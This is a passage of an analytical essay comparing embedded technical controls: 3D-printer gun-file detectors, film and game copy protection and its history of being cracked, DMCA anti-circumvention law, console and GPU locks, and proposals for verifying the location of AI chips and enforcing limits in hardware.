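The Association of 3D Printing supports the New York and California measures, but its executive chairman, Bill Decker, told the Associated Press that "it's not going to work" and called the legislation more of a political statement. He expects criminals to alter their designs or print elsewhere. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *3D Printer Surveillance*, sympathises with the goal but thinks the approach has the same flaw as copy protection, because both try to stop general-purpose computers from doing particular things.

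Privacy is a separate worry, and a detector that worked well would make it worse. Because the printer must clear every job, a program has to examine everything its owner makes. If that program runs on a company's server, the company may see unpublished inventions and private projects. Screening on the printer itself would avoid this, but it would have the same drawbacks as screening on a benchtop synthesizer. New York's definitions seem to allow both arrangements, so the working group's recommendations could make a large difference.

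Barros Farrar reports critics' fears that companies could later use the system to block copies of spare parts or fan art, and that governments could use it to block protest symbols. There are no current plans to do either, but I think the concern is reasonable because adding a shape to the detector's library is much easier than persuading manufacturers to install the detector in the first place.

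The free-speech objection is weaker against blocking than against the accompanying bans on sharing gun files. In February 2026 a federal appeals court held in a New Jersey case that the First Amendment does not protect purely functional computer code, according to States Newsroom. That decision favours the states, although it does not settle cases in which a detector refuses a sculpture or a film prop. The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm raised a different objection, telling the Associated Press that such measures restrict only responsible, law-abiding Americans.

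### What is known about detection products

Opponents sometimes claim that the technology can't exist. NRA-ILA's *California* (2026), which urges a veto of AB 2047, says 3D-printing professionals believe that blocking technology "does not exist and cannot be built". But Julian Chultarsky of Physna, an Ohio company that makes software for searching by shape, told the Associated Press that "geometric search is mature" and ready for this problem.

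Part of this disagreement is about what counts as success. Refusing an exact copy of a well-known gun file is a modest task, and I expect existing software could do it with few false alarms. Recognising any design that would work as a gun part, including new and altered ones, is much harder and may be impossible from shape alone. New York's statutory definition seems to describe the harder task, but the working group can recommend minimum performance standards, so it could choose a standard closer to the easier one. Such a detector might stop a teenager who downloads a popular file, but it would do little against anyone more capable.

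Physna gave no detection or error rates with its claim, and no independent test of any product for this purpose appears to have been published. Software that finds similar parts in an engineering firm's catalogue may work well there, but the firm's engineers are not trying to defeat it. A useful test would measure how many known gun files the detector catches, how many altered ones it catches, and how often it refuses ordinary prints. It would also have to let skilled people try to remove the detector from a printer they own, because a recognition score doesn't measure how hard the detector is to remove.

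## Copy protection on films and games

Copy protection, more generally called digital rights management (DRM), is technology that limits how a buyer can copy or use digital works. Film studios and game publishers have spent about thirty years selling products with DRM to customers who are skilled, patient and keen to remove it. Their experience provides plenty of evidence on how hard an embedded control is to remove. Nobody yet has comparable evidence for gun-part detectors.

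DRM usually relies on encryption, which scrambles a film or game so that only someone with the right key can use it. Encryption works well when a sender and a recipient both want to keep a message from a third person, but with DRM the recipient is also the person the sender wants to restrain. A customer who buys a film must be able to watch it, so their player has to hold the scrambled film, a key that unlocks it and the instructions for using the key. The maker can hide the key or make it harder to extract, but the player can't show the film without it.

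Copy protection that stops 99.9% of customers from copying can still fail if the remaining few share their unprotected copies. This idea later became known as the darknet hypothesis.

### DVDs

DVD players first went on sale in Japan in late 1996. Most commercial films on DVD used the Content Scramble System (CSS), which gave each licensed manufacturer a player key. Every protected disc held several hundred copies of its own key, each encrypted with a different player key, so any licensed player could decrypt one of them.

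If a manufacturer's key leaked, the licensing body could in theory leave that manufacturer's entry off future discs. But every player the manufacturer had sold would then have been unable to play new films. Leaving the entry off also wouldn't have helped much, because the encryption was weak. Its keys were only 40 bits long, partly because the United States restricted exports of strong cryptography at the time.

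In October 1999 a 15-year-old Norwegian, Jon Lech Johansen, and two anonymous programmers released DeCSS, a program that removed CSS protection from DVDs. CSS had lasted about three years. The industry could not fix this, because replacing CSS would have made new discs unreadable on the players people already owned. Johansen said the aim was to watch DVDs on Linux, a free operating system. Linux had no licensed DVD player then, so even honest owners had a reason to want a bypass.

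The studios tried to suppress the program. In 2000 a federal court in New York barred the hacker magazine *2600* from posting it or linking to it, and an appeals court upheld the order the next year. By then copies were all over the internet. Protesters printed the code on T-shirts, and one programmer rewrote it as a long series of haiku to argue that code is speech. Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen, but the courts acquitted him twice in 2003.

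Legal action worked better against companies. In 2004 US courts stopped 321 Studios from selling its DVD-copying software, and in 2009 a court blocked a similar product from RealNetworks. Manufacturers of DVD players still needed a CSS licence, which required them to respect limits on copying and the region codes that stopped a disc bought on one continent from playing on another. So CSS kept some influence over what ordinary shops sold long after bypasses had become easy to find.

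Moshirnia's *Giant Pink Scorpions*, a law article on piracy, concludes that DRM and lawsuits failed to control the copying of music and films and arguably damaged both industries' reputations. That fairly describes how much piracy there was, but it's harder to say how much there would have been without DRM and lawsuits. DVD sales kept growing for several years after 1999, which suggests that the studios needed copy protection less than they had thought.

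### Blu-ray and keys that can be revoked

The designers of the next system, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), had learned from CSS. AACS, which protected Blu-ray and its short-lived rival HD DVD from 2006, used much longer keys and a well-tested cipher. It also let the licensing body block a particular player without blocking all the others.

Each AACS player holds a set of device keys, which it uses to process a block of data on each disc. If the keys haven't been revoked, this produces a result that helps unlock the film. If a player's keys leak, the licensing body issues a new version of the block, designed so that the leaked keys no longer produce the right result but other players' keys still do. Studios put the new block on future discs.

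Individual hackers publicly defeated the system in December 2006, within a year of the first discs, and in early 2007 others published a key that opened the existing films. The licensing body revoked the keys of the software player involved, so its users had to install an update to play new releases. In May 2007, about a week before the first discs with the revocation were due in shops, reports appeared that somebody had already obtained the new key.

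Revocation protects only later releases, and only until the next leak, which in this case came almost immediately. The leaked key still opens discs that people already own, and revocation doesn't affect copies already made. The licensing body also has to know which player's keys leaked, and a careful attacker can share unprotected films without revealing that. Revoking a standalone player is harder on its owner than revoking a software player, because many people never connect a standalone player to the internet and may not know how to update it.

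The attempt to suppress the published key failed even more badly than the attempt to suppress DeCSS. In spring 2007 the licensing body demanded that websites remove the key, and the news-sharing site Digg began deleting posts that contained it. On 1 May Digg's users flooded the site with the key, and Digg stopped deleting the posts that evening. People put the key in songs and on T-shirts, and it spread to a huge number of web pages, since a short string of characters is even easier to copy than a program. The licensing body had very little to gain from its demands because it was already replacing that key on future discs.

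### Streaming

Unlike the publisher of a disc, a streaming service can change the copy protection on a film after releasing it. When a subscriber presses play, the device requests a key from the service's licence server, which grants or refuses it and sets the picture quality allowed. This is a form of remote authorisation. If a phone model is found to be insecure, the service can deny it the highest picture quality or block it altogether, and can replace the encryption on its whole catalogue without requiring anyone to buy new hardware.

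Widevine, Google's widely used copy-protection system for streaming, sorts devices into security levels. At the highest level, a protected part of the chip decrypts and processes the video. At the lowest, ordinary software does this, and many services send such devices only standard definition. In January 2019 a security researcher announced that they had broken the lowest level. The damage was limited because the best copies were not available at that level.

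The service can also close an account. Some suppliers put a different invisible watermark in the video for each customer or session so that they can trace a leaked copy. Neither measure applies to the owner of a DVD player.

Even so, unprotected copies of popular streaming series often appear within hours of release. The decrypted picture has to reach a screen in somebody's home, and a subscriber who loses an account can open another. Streaming controls protect the subscription better than they protect an individual film. Cutting off a customer ends access to thousands of titles and everything the service adds later, and most people care more about that than about keeping a copy of one episode.

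### How much Denuvo is worth to a publisher

PC games are the best case for measuring what copy protection achieves. Denuvo, an Austrian company owned by the security firm Irdeto, sells software that publishers build into a game to make its licence checks harder to alter. Crackers, the people who remove such protection, have defeated it within days in some games and only after months in others. Researchers can use this variation to estimate how much money publishers gain when a crack is delayed.

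William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, studied how Denuvo copy protection affects game revenue in *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, published in *Entertainment Computing*. The paper covers 86 Denuvo games released between September 2014 and the end of 2022 on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. Publishers rarely disclose weekly sales, so Volckmann estimated relative changes in sales from the number of new user reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of active players, as described in KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

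It is hard to know what a cracked game would have earned if nobody had cracked it. Comparing it with games of the same age that are still protected works only if the two groups are otherwise similar. The comparison would mislead if, for example, crackers went for the most popular games first. Volckmann looked for traits that predicted an early crack and found none. TechSpot lists popularity, price, genre and gameplay among the traits that made no difference, and heise's *Games* adds user ratings. Among games that crackers were interested in, the timing of cracks looked random, so the comparison is probably about as close to an experiment as research on this subject will get.

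A crack reduced a game's revenue by about 19% on average in each week after it appeared. According to App2Top, the total loss was about 20% of the game's revenue if the crack appeared in the week of release, 5% if it appeared six weeks later and almost nothing after twelve weeks.

If piracy takes a roughly constant 19% of each week's sales once a game is cracked, the total loss is 19% of the revenue still to come. A 5% loss from a crack at six weeks then implies that about a quarter of the revenue is still to come, since 0.05 divided by 0.19 is about 0.26. For a game that would have earned $50 million, a crack in the first week costs about $10 million and a crack at six weeks about $2.5 million. Delaying the crack by six weeks therefore prevents about three-quarters of the loss that permanent protection would prevent.

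Denuvo usually went uncracked for the first twelve weeks in this sample. TechSpot reports that it protected about 15% of total revenue on average. heise gives the same average and a median of 20%, but describes the figures as a shortfall over the first twelve weeks. The average may be lower than the median because most games got nearly the full benefit, while a minority that were cracked early got little.

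The estimates use reviews and player counts as a stand-in for sales, and they show negligible sales after twelve weeks, which is surprising for games that stay on sale for years. More important, every game in the sample had Denuvo, so the study can be used to compare protected games with cracked ones, but not to count the customers who refused to buy a game because of Denuvo. Publishers also pay for the software, and players complain that it slows games down. The net benefit must therefore be smaller than 15%, and for some games it could be negative.

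Volckmann saw little justification for keeping Denuvo longer than three months. Several large publishers eventually remove it, although KitGuru says most take around a year. In 2026, IO Interactive removed it from its James Bond game two months after launch without giving a reason, according to TechSpot's *007 First Light drops Denuvo from Steam version* (2026).

### Denuvo in 2026

Volckmann's results cover a period when Denuvo usually resisted cracking for long enough, but 2026 has been unusually bad for it. Denuvo has had bad periods before, and it recovered after Schneier (2017) noted how quickly it could fail in *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*.

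Early in the year, a new type of bypass let pirates play Denuvo games on the day of release. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* reports that crackers claimed to have bypassed every Denuvo game except those for virtual reality. Irdeto said at the end of March that it was working on stronger versions of Denuvo. The new bypasses weakened the security of the user's computer, which put some players off, but traditional cracks without that drawback also kept appearing. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* reports that one anonymous person released five of these traditional cracks in one day in September.

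Denuvo itself lists the Bond game among those whose protection this cracker had defeated, so the protection had probably failed before IO Interactive removed it, or soon after.

If bypasses on the day of release became normal, Denuvo would be worth almost nothing by Volckmann's figures, even before subtracting its cost. No comparable study covers 2026, and a stronger version of Denuvo might restore some of the delay before games are bypassed. For now, buying Denuvo is a much bigger gamble for a publisher than it was a few years ago.

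A control that is certain to fail eventually can still be worth paying for if most of what it protects loses its value first. This remains true despite Denuvo's current troubles. A big game earns much of its money in the first few weeks after release, and each illegal copy after that costs the publisher very little. Few dangerous things lose their value so quickly. A design for a 3D-printed gun works as well after three years as on the first day, so a control on 3D printers that was broken after twelve weeks would achieve almost nothing.

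### The law against bypassing

Because copy protection often fails, copyright owners asked for a law to back it up. The WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996 required its members to provide legal remedies against bypassing copy protection. Congress responded in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), whose section 1201 generally makes it unlawful to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. The section also bans distributing tools designed for that purpose. A person can violate the ban on circumvention without infringing any copyright, for instance by unlocking a purchased film to watch it on another device.

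Article 6 of the European Union's 2001 copyright directive similarly covers both bypassing copy protection and the tools for doing it, but it treats legitimate uses differently. If copyright owners don't voluntarily make certain permitted uses possible, such as some teaching uses, national governments must ensure that they do. This duty doesn't apply to works supplied on demand under a contract, which includes much of streaming.

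Anyone harmed by a violation of section 1201 can sue, even without owning the copyright. Denuvo relied on this in September 2026, when it sued a cracker it knew only as voices38 in federal court in California over 26 games that belong to other companies. Van der Sar believes it was Denuvo's first case against a cracker in a US court.

The court let Denuvo demand identifying details from Discord, Reddit and Valve, which runs Steam. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* reports that Discord had a deleted username and no email address, while Reddit objected and handed over nothing. Valve supplied records for seven accounts, with differing billing names and data pointing to at least five countries. In late November, a few days after the cracker released a new crack, Denuvo asked for another 90 days.

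The suit may have affected others. *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti* (Tagliaferri, 2026) reported that a separate group closed after Denuvo filed the suit, while cracks from elsewhere continued. A judgment would also make it easier to get accounts and download links removed. As with DVDs, the law has more influence over people and companies that a court can find than over those it can't.

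### Exemptions, repair and security research

Congress expected that section 1201 would sometimes block lawful activities, so it created some permanent exemptions and a procedure for temporary ones. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Petitioners must show that the ban is more likely than not to harm users' ability to make noninfringing uses of a class of works over the next three years (Federal Register, 2024). The 2024 round renewed several exemptions, including those for using film excerpts in teaching, documentaries and noncommercial videos. One academic explained that remix artists prefer footage from DVDs and Blu-ray because its quality survives editing.

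Repairers object that a law meant to protect films now protects the software in tractors and kitchen equipment. If a machine's diagnostic functions are behind a digital lock, its owner may have to call the manufacturer even for a simple fault. Manufacturers reply that unlocking the software could expose it to copying, and that badly modified machines can be unsafe. In 2024, with the support of federal antitrust regulators, repairers won an exemption for commercial food preparation equipment in shops and restaurants (Ritti, 2024, *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions*). Vehicle owners also gained the right to access their vehicles' operating data. But the Register refused to extend the repair exemption to industrial devices, according to Mondaq's *Final Rule on DMCA Grants Circumvention Exemptions*.

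A temporary exemption permits the bypass but not the sale of a tool for it, so a farmer may be allowed to unlock a tractor but have no lawful way to buy the tool. Someone also has to petition for each renewal. In the 2024 round, nobody petitioned to renew the exemption that let people with physical disabilities use alternative controls for video games, so the Register didn't recommend renewing it. The EU has gone further on repair. Under a 2024 directive that applies from July 2026, manufacturers of certain goods may not use software to obstruct repairs without a legitimate reason, although protecting intellectual property can count as one.

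Security researchers also complain that the threat of a lawsuit can keep dangerous flaws secret. In 2005 Sony BMG sold millions of music CDs whose copy protection installed hidden software that left customers' computers open to attack. J. Alex Halderman, then a graduate student at Princeton, had found the problem about a month before it became public, but delayed announcing it while he consulted lawyers about the DMCA. Section 1201 has permanent exemptions for security testing and encryption research, and the Librarian has granted a broader temporary one since 2015. These exemptions have probably reduced the problem a good deal, but researchers who work on something new may still not know whether they are covered.

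AI researchers raised this worry in the 2024 round. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI platforms to study bias, and to share the findings and methods, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The proposal grew to cover "trustworthiness" research more generally, including research on sexually explicit or infringing outputs. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), which represents security interests, cited the many signatories of an open letter as evidence that legal uncertainty was likely to deter good-faith work. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, also supported the exemption.

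Opponents argued that the record contained too little evidence and that the request was too broad. Their best point, quoted in IBM's *Debate rages over DMCA Section 1201 exemption for generative AI*, was that supporters had not identified which technical protections, if any, AI models had. An exemption from the ban on bypassing such protections is of little use if the models have none.

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian agreed. Perlmutter accepted that the research mattered but found that the researchers' difficulties came from "third-party control of online platforms", as Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports. She suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to act. A company that dislikes a researcher's tests can close the researcher's account under its terms of service, and an exemption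 from section 1201 would not reopen it.

The refusal still helped researchers somewhat. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the Office also said common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, welcomed the clarification and said companies had often used the DMCA against researchers (Alger, 2024, *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*). The Office's statement is guidance, so a court could disagree, and it doesn't cover other anti-hacking laws or a platform's own rules.

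The same reasoning suggests that section 1201 does little to protect developers of open-weight models against model tampering. Anyone can open the published weights, and the guardrails limit the model's output without controlling access to the model. A developer would probably have to rely on its licence terms instead, and would first have to find out who had broken them.

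## Locks built into chips, from game consoles to AI accelerators

Most film and game protection has to run on players and computers that other companies designed. A company that designs its own chip can build a check into circuits that no update can change, and can keep keys where ordinary programs can't read them. One lock of this kind lasted four times as long as the protection on DVDs. US lawmakers now want AI chips to help enforce export controls, and some researchers want them to enforce limits on AI training too.

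### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

The usual yardstick for protected hardware is FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the devices or components that store keys and use them to encrypt or sign data. NIST, the US standards institute, issued it in 2019 to replace a version from 2001, and it applies to the modules that federal agencies use. According to an overview by the testing company atsec (2019) and the chipmaker AMD's *Physical Security*, the physical requirements rise over four levels:

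- Level 1 asks only for production-grade components.
- Level 2 adds tamper-evidence and an opaque covering.
- Level 3 adds a tamper response. The module must notice when someone opens a cover or door, and immediately erase its unprotected keys. It also needs a strong case or coating. The maker must either build in protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages or have the module tested under them.
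- Level 4 extends detection to the whole enclosure, so that coming in through a wall has the same result as opening the lid. Protection against abnormal conditions has to be built in, along with defences against deliberately induced errors.

In a typical module of the highest level, a fine mesh of wires surrounds the circuit board, and a battery keeps the sensors running when the module is unplugged. The master key has its own small memory, which a circuit wipes almost at once if the mesh breaks or the temperature leaves the expected range. The module can store everything else encrypted under the master key, so erasing a few dozen bytes makes all of it unreadable. The key is kept small so that the erasure can finish before an intruder reaches it.

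NIST calls the levels "qualitative", and they don't measure how many hours or dollars an attack would take. They also don't cover every program that a module later runs. In 2001 two Cambridge researchers, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, showed that they could extract keys from an IBM module used by banks, although its hardware had the highest rating under an earlier version of the standard. They exploited a flaw in the banking software, so they didn't have to break into the enclosure. IBM later fixed the flaw.

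### Protecting a key and controlling a machine

Erasing the key works for a bank because the key is what a thief wants, and a wiped module no longer contains it. Hardware tokens that authorise jobs on DNA synthesizers can protect their keys in the same way.

The owner of a restricted machine usually wants to use the machine rather than extract the keys in its security chip. If a 3D printer's chip erased its keys, the motors and heated nozzle would still work. The control would survive only if those parts could not run without the chip, and motors are simple components that don't authenticate their instructions. The owner could therefore bypass a Level 4 module and print a gun part, even if the module itself were almost impossible to open.

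Computer chips are better suited to this kind of control. When the restricted activity is a calculation, one piece of silicon can hold both the circuits that perform it and the circuits that check it, and separating them is much harder than replacing a printer's control board. A chip can also block any program that lacks the maker's digital signature from starting.

### The Xbox One

Games consoles are the longest-running test of locks built into chips. Console makers earn little or nothing on the machine and take a share of each game sold, so they lose money if owners can run copied games. The Xbox One, which Microsoft launched in November 2013, ran only officially signed games, according to Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked*.

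Tony Chen, a security engineer on the Xbox team, explained the design in a 2019 talk about how the console improved on its predecessors (Pure Xbox, 2026). Chen's team treated the owner as the attacker. They trusted only the main processor and assumed the owner could read or replace everything else in the box, including the memory and the hard drive. They aimed to make an attack cost more than the games it would let someone avoid buying.

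The Xbox One's security design held for more than 12 years. In 2024 a software flaw let people run their own code in one part of the system, but Microsoft soon patched it. In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented what TechSpot describes as the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. Microsoft can't patch this breach, but TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that it affects only the original model and is too complex for widespread use.

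By then Microsoft had been selling the next generation of consoles for more than five years, so the lock had held through nearly all the sales it was meant to protect. Dave Weston, the company's director of operating-system security, had called the Xbox One "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced", as quoted in OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft’s “Most Secure Product Ever”, Has Finally Been Hacked*.

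Other consoles did much worse. Hackers defeated the Xbox 360, the Xbox One's predecessor, while it was still a current product. Nintendo's Switch went on sale in March 2017, and by April 2018 researchers had published a flaw in its root of trust. Nintendo corrected the chip in new units but could not repair the more than 14 million consoles already in people's homes, because no update could change the check in their chips. The same permanence makes such a check hard for an owner to remove.

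The Xbox One's lock also lasted partly because demand for a bypass was weak. From 2016, Microsoft let owners switch an ordinary console into a developer mode and run their own programs, so hobbyists who might otherwise have broken the lock had a legitimate alternative. Many of the console's games were also available on PCs, where copying was easier. The 12 years also measures only the time until the first public bypass, and someone may have found one earlier and kept it private.

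### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining with its RTX 3060 graphics card lasted less than three weeks. In early 2021 graphics cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid the owners of computers that did a particular kind of calculation. To get more of the new cards to gamers, Nvidia designed the card's driver, the software through which a computer controls the card, to recognise Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. A company spokesman said nobody would be able to remove the limit because the driver, the chip and the card's firmware authenticated one another.

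The card went on sale on 25 February. In mid-March Nvidia released a test version of the driver for software developers that removed the limit in some configurations. The company said it had included internal development code by mistake, and withdrew the driver. By then people had saved copies and were sharing them.

Nvidia released revised cards from May 2021 with a new limiter that worked better. Third-party mining software recovered about 70% of the full speed that August, but did not recover all of it until May 2022. Four months later, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

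So the second version hindered miners somewhat for about a year, most of the time it was needed. It is less clear whether it helped gamers. Cards kept selling for well above their list prices throughout 2021, though prices might have been higher without it.

In the March failure, the card accepted the driver because it came from Nvidia, so nobody had to defeat the hardware. A signature check distinguishes the maker's software from other people's, but it cannot detect that the maker released something by accident. Any company that builds a control also needs to run its product without the control for testing and repair. If one of the internal versions that allow this gets out, users can bypass the control with it.

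The limiter's task was also harder than the console lock's. An Xbox One only had to check for a signature, whereas the graphics card had to run any program its owner chose while detecting one restricted kind of calculation. Miners had a stronger motive than console owners to get round the restriction, since bypassing the limiter roughly doubled their income from every card they ran. Once mining software included the bypass, miners needed no skill to use it.

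### Confidential computing

A business that rents a server has to trust the company that owns it. Confidential computing is meant to reduce the need for that trust. The processor keeps the customer's program and data in a protected area, often called an enclave or a trusted execution environment. It encrypts the area's contents in memory and blocks access by all other software, including the operating system. Before sending any data, the customer can use remote attestation to check that the area is genuine and is running the expected program. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell processors with features like these.

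Attestation resembles an embedded control because the party under suspicion owns the machine. This appeals to people who want to regulate AI. In principle, a data centre could use attestation to prove to a government that it was running only approved programs, without revealing its data.

Whether a government should believe an attestation depends on which attacks the vendor has promised to resist. Intel and AMD design against hostile software, including a compromised operating system and a cloud administrator with complete remote control of the server. They also cover some simple physical threats, such as the theft of a memory module. They exclude attacks in which someone opens the server and works on it with special equipment, and rely on the cloud company's guards and locked rooms to prevent those. In 2025 several academic teams showed that people with physical access and fairly cheap equipment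 could defeat these protections on current server processors, and even obtain false attestations, so an attestation is weak evidence about a machine whose owner has a strong reason to cheat.

This is tolerable for the usual customer, a large cloud company, which would risk its whole business by tampering with its own servers and has good reason to keep strangers away from them. Guards at a data centre full of smuggled chips work for the smuggler, so they wouldn't stop the smuggler from tampering with the chips.

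### Checking where AI chips are

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have repeatedly evaded the rules. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers as of early 2026. The true number is very uncertain, since only detected smuggling leaves a record, but the existence of smuggling is no longer in dispute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

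Tavenner's article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise. He and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five kinds of method for checking chips' locations: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They wanted a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and ping-based verification, a form of geolocation, met all four criteria.

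Ping-based verification limits how far away a chip can be by timing a signal's round trip. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its own key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, and the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but making it seem nearer would require a signal faster than light in fibre. For this reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the US think tank IAPS, describes the method as harder to falsify than GPS.

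It is also much less precise than GPS. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET figure of about 20 miles at best. That is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centres, but enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China. IAPS judged that a version needing only new software would be feasible and fairly cheap.

Location checks work mainly by detecting smuggling. The chip keeps working wherever it is, and a smuggler can keep it from replying, but a chip that stops replying is a reason to visit the buyer and ask where it went. The method needs some tamper-resistance because the server locates whatever device holds the key, and the check assumes that device is still the chip. An inspector who counts the chips in a building doesn't need that assumption.

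Feldgoise's team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that qualified, physical inspections and ping-based checks. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar. Tavenner also reports that Feldgoise thinks ping-based checks have serious limitations and inspections remain a useful supplement, especially for following up a suspicious result. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the added cost would deter.

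Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it. An article in Tech Policy Press notes that a chip in Singapore could be serving a US company's customers, or a middleman linked to China could be using it to train models. Export enforcement doesn't need continuous tracking, and Nvidia already has a tool in use that reports location, so the article's other objection, that tracking chips in real time isn't feasible at scale, is weaker now.

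In a press release of 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that the tool, called Fleet Intelligence, covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It also said it would start requiring the tool for "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date. Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their own chips for government audits, so it depends a good deal on their cooperation. It should be most useful for noticing that a legitimate buyer's chips have gone missing. A front company set up to smuggle chips has less reason to keep the tool running once it has them, and in that case Nvidia will still have to rely on visits to customers' sites.

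### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location checking. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the effort gained urgency after an indictment the week before accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

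By July the bill looked likely to become part of the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Senator Banks's website. Semafor later reported that the White House opposed it. In mid-November the act seemed close to passing but was not yet law. Negotiators were still working on the defence bill, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December.

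The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, but it doesn't have to be built into the chip. An earlier text, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists periodic on-site audits, certifications by a US-headquartered company that keeps control of the chips, ping-based checks, and other mechanisms that the Commerce Secretary may choose.

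Every named option on that list is a way to detect diversion. None of them stops a diverted chip from working, so the act requires much less of the hardware than a console lock does. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the act's "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, and that a company that knows the date can rearrange its stock before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspections avoid this by giving little warning. The Commerce Department could fix the problem in its rules.

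In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him in technical discussions that of course they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account easier to believe.

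### Chips that would enforce limits themselves

Some researchers have proposed going further, with chips that could refuse forbidden work or stop running when their permission expires. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers argue for such chips in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. One of their ideas, known as remote authorisation, is an operating licence that a chip would have to renew regularly. If a regulator learned that a chip had been diverted, it could decline to renew the licence, and the chip would stop working or slow down. Unlike a location check, this depends on preventing the owner from tampering with the chip.

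Aarne, Fist and Withers observe that much of the required technology is already in common use, including on AI chips, but would need hardening against serious attackers. How much depends on the setting. Existing features may be enough where owners have little wish to cheat. Tamper-evidence and occasional inspections can restrain owners who would cheat but need to avoid being caught. The hardest case is an owner who attacks the chip without caring who knows, such as a smuggler's customer in China, because then the hardware alone has to withstand the attack.

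The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure that contains an AI chip, its memory and a second, general-purpose chip called the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so it can read the data and instructions that go in and out. It can sign statements about them or enforce a set of rules. If someone tampers with the enclosure, both chips erase their secrets.

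Erasing secrets would leave the owner with a working AI chip and no guarantee processor to restrain it. The design therefore has an optional second response, which permanently disables the AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. This addresses the weakness of the bank module as a model for controlling machines, because the AI chip is inside the enclosure and a break-in would disable it.

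Slowing down an attacker who wants to unlock thousands of chips achieves little unless each attempt also risks destroying the chip. Suppose, for illustration, that a skilled worker needs one day to open an enclosure safely and that an AI chip costs $30,000. Unlocking 10,000 chips would take about 40 years of labour, which 40 people could do in a year for perhaps $8 million. The chips themselves would cost $300 million, so a government would hardly notice the extra expense. If half the chips destroyed themselves during the work, however, the loss would be $150 million.

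Self-destruction has drawbacks for honest owners. If a bank's module erases itself by mistake, the bank can reload its keys from a backup, but nobody can repair blown fuses. AI chips also run hot and need fast connections to many other chips, so a sealed box around each one is harder to engineer than a box around a bank's key store. Customers abroad may not want a chip that somebody else could disable. In 2025, after Chinese officials questioned it about possible backdoors, Nvidia argued publicly that its chips should not have "kill switches", partly because hackers might exploit them.

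*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also examines less drastic versions. Some would add parts to existing chips or change only their firmware or software. Others would work through the network connections between chips. The network approach is promising because training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together, so a control on their connections could matter even if some chips were not subject to it. Cheaper versions could also arrive sooner, though they would generally be easier to defeat.

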